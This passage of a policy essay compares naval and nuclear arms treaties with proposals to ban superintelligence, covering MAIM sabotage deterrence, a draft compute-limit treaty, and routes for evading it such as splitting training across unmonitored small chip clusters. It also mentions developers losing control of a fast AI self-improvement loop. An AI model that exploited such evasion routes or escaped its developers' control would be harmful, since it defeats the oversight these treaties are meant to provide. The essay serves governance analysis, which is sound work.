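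For the heavy cruisers of the 1920s, s(1 + r) was probably well below 1, because navies built far less tonnage in cruisers than they gave up in capital ships. Cruisers were also less powerful than battleships, so both spending and danger probably fell.

American MIRVs don't fit the calculation, because F was close to zero and the danger still grew.

The money the treaty freed (F) is also hard to estimate. It is very large if it includes the cost of the fleets that admirals planned, but much smaller if it includes only ships that legislatures would have paid for.

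### What made movement likely

Countries shifted effort most readily when another weapon could do the job of the one a treaty limited. Japanese officers wanted heavy cruisers to make up for the battleships they lacked, and later used torpedo boats to make up for a lack of destroyers. Offensive missiles are a poor substitute for missile defences, because extra warheads can protect a country's cities only by destroying the enemy's missiles before launch. That might have been a reason to build accurate warheads after the ABM Treaty was signed in 1972, but the United States had already been aiming at Soviet forces for years.

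Idle shipyards and laboratories did less than one might expect to push rivalry into other weapons. British yards were short of work in the 1920s, yet the government did not order enough cruisers to keep them all open. Laboratories had more influence because they could offer governments nearly finished designs, as they did with the cruise missile. But they did this without treaties too. In Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser to the American President, wrote that each superpower "is running an arms race with itself". He thought neither would lag for long in developing a new weapon, so each had to work harder just to stay equally safe.

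Limits on numbers alone encouraged countries to make each permitted weapon more capable, as the superpowers did by putting several warheads on each missile (MIRVs). The 1922 treaty instead limited the size of cruisers but not their number. The London treaty left countries less room to work around its limits, because it capped the total tonnage of light cruisers as well as the size of their guns.

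Where treaties set size thresholds, designers could aim just below them, as Japan's did with the carrier Ryujo and small torpedo boats. The Soviet Union benefited from the lack of a threshold for heavy missiles.

A ban's definition can leave a gap even when it contains no numerical limit. Before the First World War, governments had banned poison gas only when it came from projectiles. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that when Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres, this was technically legal. They contrast this with a later ban on lasers designed to blind people, which depends on the weapon's purpose and not its power, so an engineer can't escape it by making a slightly weaker laser. But defining a weapon by its purpose works best when it has one obvious use, and it would not have helped with cruisers, which had several.

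Lamberth and Scharre also find that complete bans have generally held better in wartime than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances, partly because simple rules help enemies see where the line is. This is a reason to expect better compliance with a complete ban, but a country that fully obeys one can still put its effort into something the ban doesn't cover.

Political bargains at home could matter as much as the wording of a treaty. The Japanese navy in 1930 and the American military in 1972 both used their influence over ratification to get money for other weapons.

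### Is a shift the normal result?

Costlow makes the general claim most strongly, writing that agreements typically "merely shift" competition. He contrasts this with Charles Evans Hughes's promise that the Washington Treaty "absolutely ends" the naval race, and he is right that Hughes promised too much. He also sensibly advises drafters to weigh the benefits of a limit against the chance that it will encourage competition where the other country is stronger.

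But Costlow also draws the lesson from the Washington conference that treaties usually confirm decisions governments have already made, which makes the claim harder to defend. He cites Britain's 1919 rule that the armed services had to budget on the assumption of no great war for ten years, and the money troubles that made Japan's planned fleet impossible. If governments were already giving up on battleships, the treaty freed little money for cruisers. A treaty can shift much effort only when it stops something that governments would otherwise have paid for.

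Costlow's recent example has a similar problem. He suggests that New START, which dates from 2010, may have shifted Russian competition into intermediate-range missiles and shorter-range nuclear weapons by limiting long-range ones. But in a 2021 essay for CSBA, a defence research institute, the former American diplomat and Pentagon official Eric Edelman says he thinks Russia decided to develop the intermediate-range missiles around 2008. Russia's defence minister was complaining about the ban on such missiles by 2005, and in 2007 he said Russia wanted them to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. The 1987 treaty still banned ground-launched missiles of that range, so Russia was breaking an existing limit rather than moving into an area that no treaty controlled.

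Edelman accepts that the naval limits shifted competition to weapons they did not restrict. But he concludes that Cold War agreements often approved programmes officials already wanted, or helped officials justify them. For the nuclear weapons in the table, this conclusion is more accurate than Costlow's claim. A treaty may help officials protect a programme that it did not cause.

### Why treaties limit what is easy to see

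Most of these treaties limited large, visible objects such as battleships and missile silos. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this by a tradeoff in any inspection. A country must reveal enough to prove it is complying, but the same information may help its rival attack or outbuild it.

In their model, one country might arm in secret while another watches it. The first country keeps to a deal if cheating would cost it at least as much as it expects to gain. Leaving out the model's discount for future periods, the condition is:

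[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching country detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. S is what the two countries save by avoiding an arms race or war, and the watching country can offer up to that amount as a reward for obeying. The cheating country loses the reward if it is caught or if it succeeds, because success makes the new weapons visible to everyone.

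With invented values of 0.2 for λ, 10 for S, 50 for G and 2 for k, the temptation on the right is 8. If the watcher detects 90 per cent of attempts, the left side is 9.2 and the deal holds. If it detects 10 per cent, the left side is 2.8 and the deal fails. With these values, the watcher needs to detect at least 75 per cent of attempts for the deal to hold.

Spies and newspapers could meet such a standard for battleships, which took years to build, usually in the open. They could not for aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, or for armies, because conscription gave governments trained men they could call up quickly. Inspectors could have helped, and the Allies had used them in Germany after 1918. But the Admiralty feared that inspectors in Britain would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and ministers worried that France would then doubt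 Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. American officials feared that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

The same reasoning helps explain the 1972 freeze. Coe and Vaynman argue that talks on a similar freeze failed in 1964, and that SALT later succeeded because satellites had made missile launchers easier to watch.

If governments can limit only what their rivals can see, any effort a treaty displaces will tend to go into weapons that are harder to see and therefore harder to limit later. The cruise missile fits this pattern well. Heavy cruisers don't, because they were almost as easy to watch as battleships. Governments left their numbers unlimited in 1922 for political reasons, including France's refusal to extend the ratios to cruisers. MIRVs don't fit well either, since American intelligence could have watched for tests.

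Coe and Vaynman may also be too confident about what spies could detect. They cite the Admiralty's view that it would easily detect a large breach of the tonnage limits. But Japan built heavy cruisers about 30 per cent over their declared weight, and American officials still lacked firm evidence of the Yamato months after work on it probably began. The limits seem to have lasted partly because members overestimated their ability to detect violations.

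Governments have sometimes found ways to inspect weapons that are hard to see. In the first talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The second round produced a narrower plan, in which a sensor at one missile factory could show whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it. These changes allowed the 1987 treaty to ban a class of mobile missiles that satellites alone could not monitor.

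### Steering rivalry towards safer weapons

Negotiators might try to choose where competition goes. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960), Thomas Schelling, an economist who became one of the main theorists of nuclear deterrence, argued that arms control need not mean disarmament. He wanted each superpower to have forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, but could not destroy the other's forces in a first strike. He accepted the disturbing result that a weapon able to hit only cities could be safer than one able to hit missiles, because neither side would gain by using it first.

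Schelling developed the idea with Morton Halperin in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). CSBA's essay quotes their three aims, which were to make war less likely, reduce the cost of preparing for it and limit the violence if it came. They left open whether the best agreements would reduce some forces, increase others or change the kinds of weapon countries had. By this standard, growth in a weapon that a treaty doesn't limit is bad only if it makes one of those aims harder to achieve.

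By this standard, the Interim Agreement had both good and bad effects. It let each country replace older launchers with submarine tubes, which was fairly safe because an attacker could not easily find submarines at sea. It also let both countries put several accurate warheads on each silo-based missile, which made striking first more attractive. A treaty that encouraged the submarines and banned the multiple warheads would have followed Schelling and Halperin's advice much more closely.

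Steering rivalry is difficult because negotiators have to predict how weapons will develop. In 1922 few of them could have known how much aircraft would improve by 1941, but they did limit carriers, which made the mistake less serious.

Another difficulty is that rivals may not want the same kind of stability. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) argues that classifying weapons as stabilizing or destabilizing gives little useful guidance today, because Russia and China have aims beyond preventing war. This is a good reason to doubt that a rival will voluntarily choose safer weapons. It is a weaker argument against the distinction itself, because a missile that is vulnerable in its silo and can destroy several enemy missiles remains dangerous in a crisis whatever its owner intends.

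### When the shift is the purpose

The most serious objection to treating a shift to other weapons as a failure is that the officials behind the treaty may have wanted it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes between disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival as aims, and shows that governments often pursue more than one at once. Laird and Kissinger wanted competition in technology to continue, so for them, more American warheads on the same number of missiles showed that the policy was working.

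The negotiators sought advantage in 1922 too. Costlow quotes Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister, telling colleagues that although Japan's ratio was inferior, "it will be to our advantage to keep them tied down" to it. Katō expected the Americans to build far more ships without a treaty, while Hughes doubted that Congress would pay even to fortify the Pacific islands, so each man could think his country had gained.

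Laird and Kissinger were looking for an advantage, and they got one, though it lasted only until the Soviet Union deployed its own multiple warheads. Their motive is hard to reconcile with the claim, in the foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026), that American idealism about arms control agreements leads to results that predictably harm the United States.

The objection is right that one can't call a treaty a failure without knowing its purpose. The governments that met at Washington wanted to save money, and they did, even though they kept building cruisers. But if one government wanted the rivalry to shift to another weapon to gain an advantage, its rivals have no reason to call the result a success, and neither do people in other countries who would suffer in a war. When the purpose is to reduce a danger that all the parties share, a planned shift helps only if the new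 weapon is safer than the old one, or if the parties build so much less of it that the total danger falls.

Judging a treaty's effects by what officials intended can also be misleading. Laird wanted competition to continue outside the 1972 limits, but most of the money he requested was for weapons already under way.

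## Proposals to forbid superintelligence and leave other AI competition open

Laird and Kissinger wanted a limit on missile launchers that left competition open where the United States was strong. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a similar arrangement for AI, although their first aim is to prevent a catastrophe. States would stop each other from racing to superintelligence but would go on competing in AI chips, drones and economic strength. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

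### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

The three argue that superintelligence would speed up every kind of military research. If only one state had it, that state might learn to find hidden submarines or build a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. They expect the fastest route to superintelligence to be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. In their example, one system works 100 times as fast as a human researcher and its owner runs 10,000 copies. Even if research as a whole went only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year. They also think the developers would probably lose control of a recursion run at full speed. Rivals would therefore have reason to fear such a project whether it succeeded or failed.

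Hendrycks and colleagues expect those rivals to sabotage the project before it finishes, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The sabotage could range from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks and, at the extreme, physical attacks on data centres. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to start the project. In its basic form MAIM needs no treaty, and Hendrycks and colleagues believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because large data centres are hard to protect. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars.

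The rest of the strategy is to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and to compete in everything else. The paper suggests that superpowers "channel their competition into other arenas", and names chip production and drone manufacturing. Bull and Gerard Smith used almost the same words, but as a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues also want armed forces to use AI in command and in cyberattacks, with human approval for the most serious decisions.

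The plan thus includes shifting rivalry to drones and chips, which would reduce danger if competing in them is safer than competing in superintelligence. This is probably true of drones. The paper warns that large numbers of them could start an unintended clash near a disputed border, but it treats general-purpose AI as the larger danger.

Chips are a more awkward choice because they are also the main input to superintelligence. The paper cites a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. Building more cruisers in the 1920s brought a navy no closer to having more battleships, but a country that won a competition in AI chips would be better placed to build the superintelligence its rivals want to prevent.

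The standoff is also meant to be temporary. Hendrycks and colleagues think states could develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision, after a period of economic growth and better relations.

### What the paper takes from the ABM Treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues use the ABM Treaty as a precedent for keeping both sides vulnerable. They argue that states should agree not to fortify their data centres, since even a rumour of fortification could alarm a rival.

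The paper does not discuss which weapons the superpowers competed in after 1972. This matters less than it might seem, because the ABM Treaty probably did not cause the growth in warheads. The launcher freeze signed on the same day is a closer precedent for a plan that limits one kind of competition and leaves others open.

A more serious weakness in the comparison with the ABM Treaty is that the treaty protected each side's ability to retaliate, so that neither could gain by attacking first. An agreement to leave data centres exposed would make it easier to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence, describing it as pre-emption and comparing it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. A nuclear power with missiles at sea can still retaliate if it waits to see whether an attack is real. A state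 that waits too long to disable a superintelligence project may have no way to respond afterwards, so it has a reason to act early.

The reasoning behind the 1972 ABM Treaty implies that a limit on defences should also reduce demand for offensive weapons. If data centres stay exposed, a state can disable them with less powerful weapons. Yet the paper also advises states to expand their ability to attack AI projects through cyberspace, partly so that they never need to use missiles. Following this advice would increase competition in cyberattack, and tools developed for data centres could probably be used against other targets too.

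### Whether rivals could see each other's progress

MAIM works only if each state can tell when a rival is getting close to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can. Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but he thinks they are an unreliable guide to a rival's progress because better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less than its American competitors. Progress may also come too fast for spies to follow, and it is spread across a dozen or more laboratories. The spying needed to monitor a rival's work also looks much like the spying needed to steal it.

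Arnold worries about errors in both directions. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and fail to act until it is too late.

False alarms could be common even with good spying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has 40 large AI projects and one of them is a bid for superintelligence. Suppose also that spies recognize a dangerous project 90 per cent of the time and wrongly suspect a harmless one 10 per cent of the time. On average they would suspect 3.9 harmless projects and 0.9 dangerous ones, so fewer than one in five of their suspicions would be correct.

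Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that MAIM includes measures to reduce the problem, such as inspections, talks about which activities are unacceptable, and a known sequence of responses that starts mildly. They answer the objection that a recursion might take only days or weeks by saying that most projections give months or years. They also deny that deterrence needs exact thresholds. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on US infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how devastating the attack would have to be.

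They are right that the problem exists without MAIM. But a government that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects has more chances to act on a mistake, and its rival has a stronger reason to hide its work. Inspections would help, but they raise the difficulty Coe and Vaynman described, because an inspector who learns what a data centre is doing may also learn how to disable it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Coe and Vaynman and suggest that AI systems could inspect a site and report only whether it complies. They call this speculative, and Arnold objects to relying on tools that do not exist yet.

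### A treaty that limits training, chips and research

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt to AI development. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a halt, and that each side would continue in secret without verification and the threat of force. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attempts to write a ban that includes both verification and the threat of force. Its drafters, who say they are not experts in international law, believe that superintelligence would kill everyone.

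The draft forbids superintelligence, but nobody knows how much further progress would produce it. Aaron Scher, who helped write an earlier version of the treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares this to driving towards a cliff in fog (*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, 2025). The draft therefore sets limits that are meant to be well short of superintelligence, and treats anyone who exceeds them without permission as trying to build it.

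The main limit is on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The draft bans any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval from a new international agency, which could monitor them and order a pause. Smaller runs need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 applies to further training of a finished model, including any model that existed before the treaty.

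To enforce these limits, the agency would need to know where the chips are. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. By the draft's figures, the 16 chips can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that speed, which real training does not reach, they would need two years for 10^24 operations and a week for 10^22. The rule therefore guards the main training limit well, but it is a weaker guard against further training of existing models, since the same chips could reach the limit on such training in about ten weeks.

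Scher thinks large data centres would be easy to find, because an H100 chip uses about as much electricity as a home and a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. He thinks new chips should also be easy to track, because he estimates that about three factories worldwide make the most important component, though he admits that this is hard to confirm. He is less sure about finding small data centres that already exist.

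The agency would also have to determine what the chips were being used for. One method Scher describes is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Large training runs require the groups to exchange a great deal of data, while answering users' questions requires very little, so the owner could still run a finished model but could train a large one only very inefficiently. He says research on this method is at an early stage, and notes that better ways of training across distant sites could defeat the method.

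The draft therefore restricts research on such methods, along with work on better algorithms, new approaches to AI and more efficient chips. Scher's reasoning is similar to Bull's. AI improves through both computing power and better algorithms, so if a treaty banned only one of them, progress would continue through the other. The negotiators at London in 1930 reasoned similarly when they extended the naval limits to every major class of ship. But research, unlike ships, is very hard to see, and Scher calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. The draft suggests interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organizations.

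Under this draft treaty, states could still run existing models, train small ones and, with approval, train medium-sized ones. The agency's council could permit larger training runs by a two-thirds vote for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. The draft's prohibitions concern training, chips and research, so armed forces could use permitted AI in drones or planning.

| | MAIM | Treaty draft |
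|---|---|---|
| Main way of stopping superintelligence | Threat of sabotage | Ban with inspections, and force as a last resort |
| Training | No numerical limit | Banned above 10^24 operations |
| AI research | Open, except for fully automated research | Restricted where it would advance AI |
| AI chips | States compete to make them | Monitored, with limits on better designs |
| Drones and military AI | States compete | Allowed within the other limits |

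The two plans differ most over chips. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivalry to move into chipmaking, while the draft treaty would restrict chipmaking because better chips bring superintelligence closer. The plans are more alike on enforcement. The draft allows a state to sabotage or attack a forbidden project if it has credible evidence, explains itself publicly and accepts a review afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage could persuade rivals to accept inspections and make later agreements enforceable.

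The proposal takes only details from the treaties of 1922 and 1972. It cites the Washington Treaty for listing by name the ships that each navy had to scrap, and the ABM Treaty for limiting the number of defended sites. It also seems designed to avoid becoming outdated as such treaties do. The Washington powers had to wait about eight years for a conference on new technology, but the head of the proposed agency could tighten a training limit immediately for up to 30 days, and a majority of the council could then keep the change.

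The AI treaty's rules on leaving are much stricter than the naval treaty's. Japan gave two years' notice and then built warships without treaty limits. A country leaving the AI treaty would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence. These rules would stop a member from leaving to race ahead, if anyone could enforce them, but they would also make governments much more reluctant to join.

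### Objections from past treaties and from Chinese conduct

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues that the United States should talk to China about AI but not sign any agreements. It gives two examples as warnings. Japan openly left the naval treaties after the other powers had spent years designing their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly built a huge weapons programme. In both cases, according to R Street, the countries that obeyed the treaties were worse off.

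The naval example is weaker than R Street suggests. Japan's departure from the naval treaties also freed the United States to outbuild it, and the treaties had allowed the United States more ships than Congress paid for. The biological example is much stronger, because it shows that a large state can break a ban for years without losing the benefits of membership.

R Street adds that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because the number of parameters (adjustable values) in a model is a poor measure of what it can do. The proposed treaty would instead limit training compute, which is closer to tonnage because it depends on physical chips that inspectors can count. Compute is still an imperfect measure, as the DeepSeek case suggests, but so was tonnage, since Japan could understate the weight of its cruisers.

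In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, a National Institute for Public Policy paper, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further and say that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They add that China would gain from slowing the United States because it is behind in advanced chips and models. As evidence that China intends to cheat, they cite its conduct under trade agreements and German and Soviet violations of arms treaties. This history is a good reason to insist on inspections, but it is not direct evidence of what China plans to do about AI.

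The second claim partly undermines the first. A country that is behind has a reason to keep a treaty that holds back the leader, as Katō Tomosaburō saw in 1922. China might then value the treaty enough to obey it, or at least to avoid being caught breaking it. Japan's record fits both possibilities, since Japan stayed in the naval treaties for more than a decade but built cruisers over the treaty weight limit during that time.

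Dodge and Hochberg also think verification is nearly impossible, because the same model can draft a legal document and then a fraudulent email. They disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the part of the paper containing this argument, working from a conversation with one of them. The argument is strong against rules on how people use AI but weaker against a limit on training, because training requires many chips in one place for a long time.

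They want the United States to unilaterally deny China chips and chipmaking tools and to develop AI as fast as possible. Their own evidence shows how difficult it is to deny China chips. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with lying about where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going, and at least eleven Chinese organizations have sought to use restricted chips through cloud services. Smuggling would also be a problem under a treaty, but inspectors would at least have access to Chinese sites. And if Hendrycks and colleagues are right, an all-out American effort to reach superintelligence first would provoke China to sabotage it.

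### What governments have agreed

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, but no agreement between them limited what either could build. The Trump administration uses "superintelligence", or SI, to mean artificial intelligence in general, so a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not necessarily about AI that far exceeds human abilities.

US and Chinese trade negotiators discussed AI in September, in exchanges that *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) describes as candid and constructive. Days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue. The White House said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue was to cover both risks and benefits, and the two countries would also open a channel for reporting incidents (Stan,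 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described the plans in a speech in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to share their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, and to warn each other quickly of serious incidents. UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* gives a similar account and adds that the coming summit in Shenzhen was meant to advance the dialogue.

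Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports that, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included the agreement.

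Even if both governments honour this agreement, it restricts only how their armed forces use AI, and both remain free to build more capable systems. It also depends on what counts as a major action. The incident channel resembles the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which R Street considers the right model because it helped in crises without restricting anyone's weapons.

An agreement to limit AI capability looks unlikely while Trump is president. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle superintelligence, though he added that it had some bad elements and needed watching. Some members of Congress disagree. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development after Wang published an essay in November doubting that humans could control a vastly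 superior superintelligence.

The United States does try to limit Chinese AI, but through export restrictions that China has not agreed to. Bessent said after the summit that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. It has still licensed some sales, including Nvidia's H200.

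## Where AI rivalry would move under such a ban

If governments adopted the treaty draft's main limit, a ban on training runs of more than 10^24 operations, developers could still compete in at least five ways. They could find better algorithms, run many copies of permitted models, plan projects just under the limit, stockpile chips in case the treaty collapsed, and build military and cyber systems. Each has a rough counterpart in what navies or the superpowers did. These comparisons are inferences from the historical cases, not findings by researchers who study AI.

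### Better algorithms under the same limit

Navies fitted as much speed and gunpower as they could into the 10,000 tons that the Washington Treaty allowed a cruiser. AI developers would have the same reason to get more out of a training limit of 10^24 operations. Better algorithms and data let them train an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a fixed limit allows more capable models every year.

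If training efficiency triples each year, then after three years developers get 27 times as much from the same number of operations. If it grows sixfold each year, they get 216 times as much. A run of 10^24 operations would then match a run of 2.7 × 10^25 or 2.16 × 10^26 operations using the methods available when the treaty began. For comparison, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, says the largest runs have probably passed 10^26. At the faster rate, a limit of about a hundredth of their size would allow equivalent runs within three years.

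Nobody knows the actual rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts it at 1.6 times a year with data and model size held fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 times a year from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of 6, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests 16 to 60.

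| Source | Efficiency gain per year | Gain under a fixed limit after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | 27 times |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2–6 times | 8–216 times |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times (range 1–50) | 216 times (range 1–125,000) |
| MIRI | 16–60 times | 4,096–216,000 times |

The method that Ho and colleagues used helps explain the wide range. They combined scores on 38 tests into one capability number for each of 179 models, then fitted this equation:

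capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But there was enough data to estimate k for only three families of models, all versions of Meta's Llama. The estimates for two of the families imply a yearly factor of 4 or 5, and the estimate for the third implies 20.

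MIRI's estimate is higher partly because it includes improvements made after the main training run. It also measures how little compute later developers need to reach a level that others have already reached, which is close to what treaty drafters need to know. However, developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones. A ban would stop anyone from making new large models, so this kind of progress should slow.

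Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold, and that most of the gains may come from better data. If they do, a ban on algorithm research alone would be much less useful, although the draft published with *If Anyone Builds It* also restricts new ways of selecting and generating training data.

### Whether a limit would slow the research

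Researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so a limit on training might also slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. An earlier study had estimated that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the period's innovations on small models, added estimates from other research, and could account for less than a hundredfold gain at that scale.

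They attribute most of the rest to two changes that help more as models use more compute. The larger was the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. In their tests, a transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the older design at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. If they are right, some of the apparent progress in algorithms came from growth in compute and would stop if compute stopped growing. But their largest model had only 29 million parameters. A limit of 10^24 operations would allow far larger models, so developers would keep many of the gains that small models miss.

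Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found less reason to expect a slowdown. He estimated the computing power used to develop 36 innovations in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. Training GPT-2 took about 1/500 of the operations the treaty draft would allow for a single run, according to the estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. A quarter of the innovations took almost no operations to develop, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

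However, among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projects a median of 10^24 operations by 2028. His figures leave out failed experiments, so the true requirements may be higher. But the draft limits each training run separately, so researchers could stay under the limit by dividing a large programme of experiments into smaller runs.

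He also thinks that strict limits could push researchers towards methods that need less compute. That would be displacement of rivalry, but much of the progress in algorithms would be continuation, because it was already rapid before anyone proposed a treaty. DeepSeek, which worked under American chip restrictions, may be an early example of displacement. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that DeepSeek's V3 model used a tenth of the compute of Llama 3, the next best open model. Companies with plenty of chips were also becoming more efficient, so the restrictions may have contributed little to DeepSeek's efficiency.

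### Many copies of a permitted model

The Interim Agreement limited missile launchers but not warheads. A limit on training would likewise cap the operations used to make a model, without restricting how many copies run afterwards. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If each copy needed eight chips, a developer with 100,000 chips could run 12,500 copies at once. Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem.

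The capacity to run models is growing fast. According to March 2026 headlines in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the total memory bandwidth of AI chips, which largely determines how fast they can run big models, had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. Three more years at that rate would multiply it by 69. Final training runs account for a minority of what companies spend on computing for research and development, according to the same headlines. Under a limit on large training runs, companies could therefore keep using much of their capacity for smaller experiments and for running finished models.

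More copies of an ordinary model do not amount to superintelligence, but they become much more dangerous if they can do AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the software of their successors. If the loop can keep accelerating without more chips, AI could become extremely powerful very quickly. *The Closing Window* adds that restrictions on human researchers would then be far less effective.

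Whether such a loop could run below the limit depends on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that if small-scale results carry over to large models, researchers could run many small experiments in parallel, and automated search would be especially good at finding improvements that need little compute. Findings by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that small experiments would miss some of the most valuable improvements. The question remains open because nobody has observed AI systems carrying out research entirely under such a limit.

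AI already does some of the work of developing AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that some large technology companies claimed AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code. Their proposal would let people keep running existing models. They consider this safe only if governments act before those models can automate much of AI research. A ban on MIRVs would likewise have been easiest before the United States finished testing them.

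### Projects just under the limit

Japan planned the carrier Ryujo to be small enough to stay outside its quota. Under the draft treaty, developers would have reason to plan runs just below 10^24 operations, or just below 10^22, where they would start to need approval.

The higher limit is close to the amount of computation used to train some models already in use. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. A permitted run could match these models once training became four or five times as efficient. That would take 15 to 18 months if efficiency tripled each year, or 9 to 11 months if it grew sixfold each year. A project just under the limit is therefore no great danger at first, but it becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve.

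A developer might also spread a large training run across small sites. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. A thousand such clusters at full speed could perform 10^24 operations in under 18 hours and 10^26 in 73 days, though slow connections between the sites would waste much of their capacity. The draft counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, so this would be cheating, as Japan's false figures for its cruisers were.

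Barnett suggests several responses, including limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and lowering the cap on their size. Internet providers could also look for the data traffic that such training produces, though he thinks a competent adversary might hide it.

### Chips and power ready for an exit

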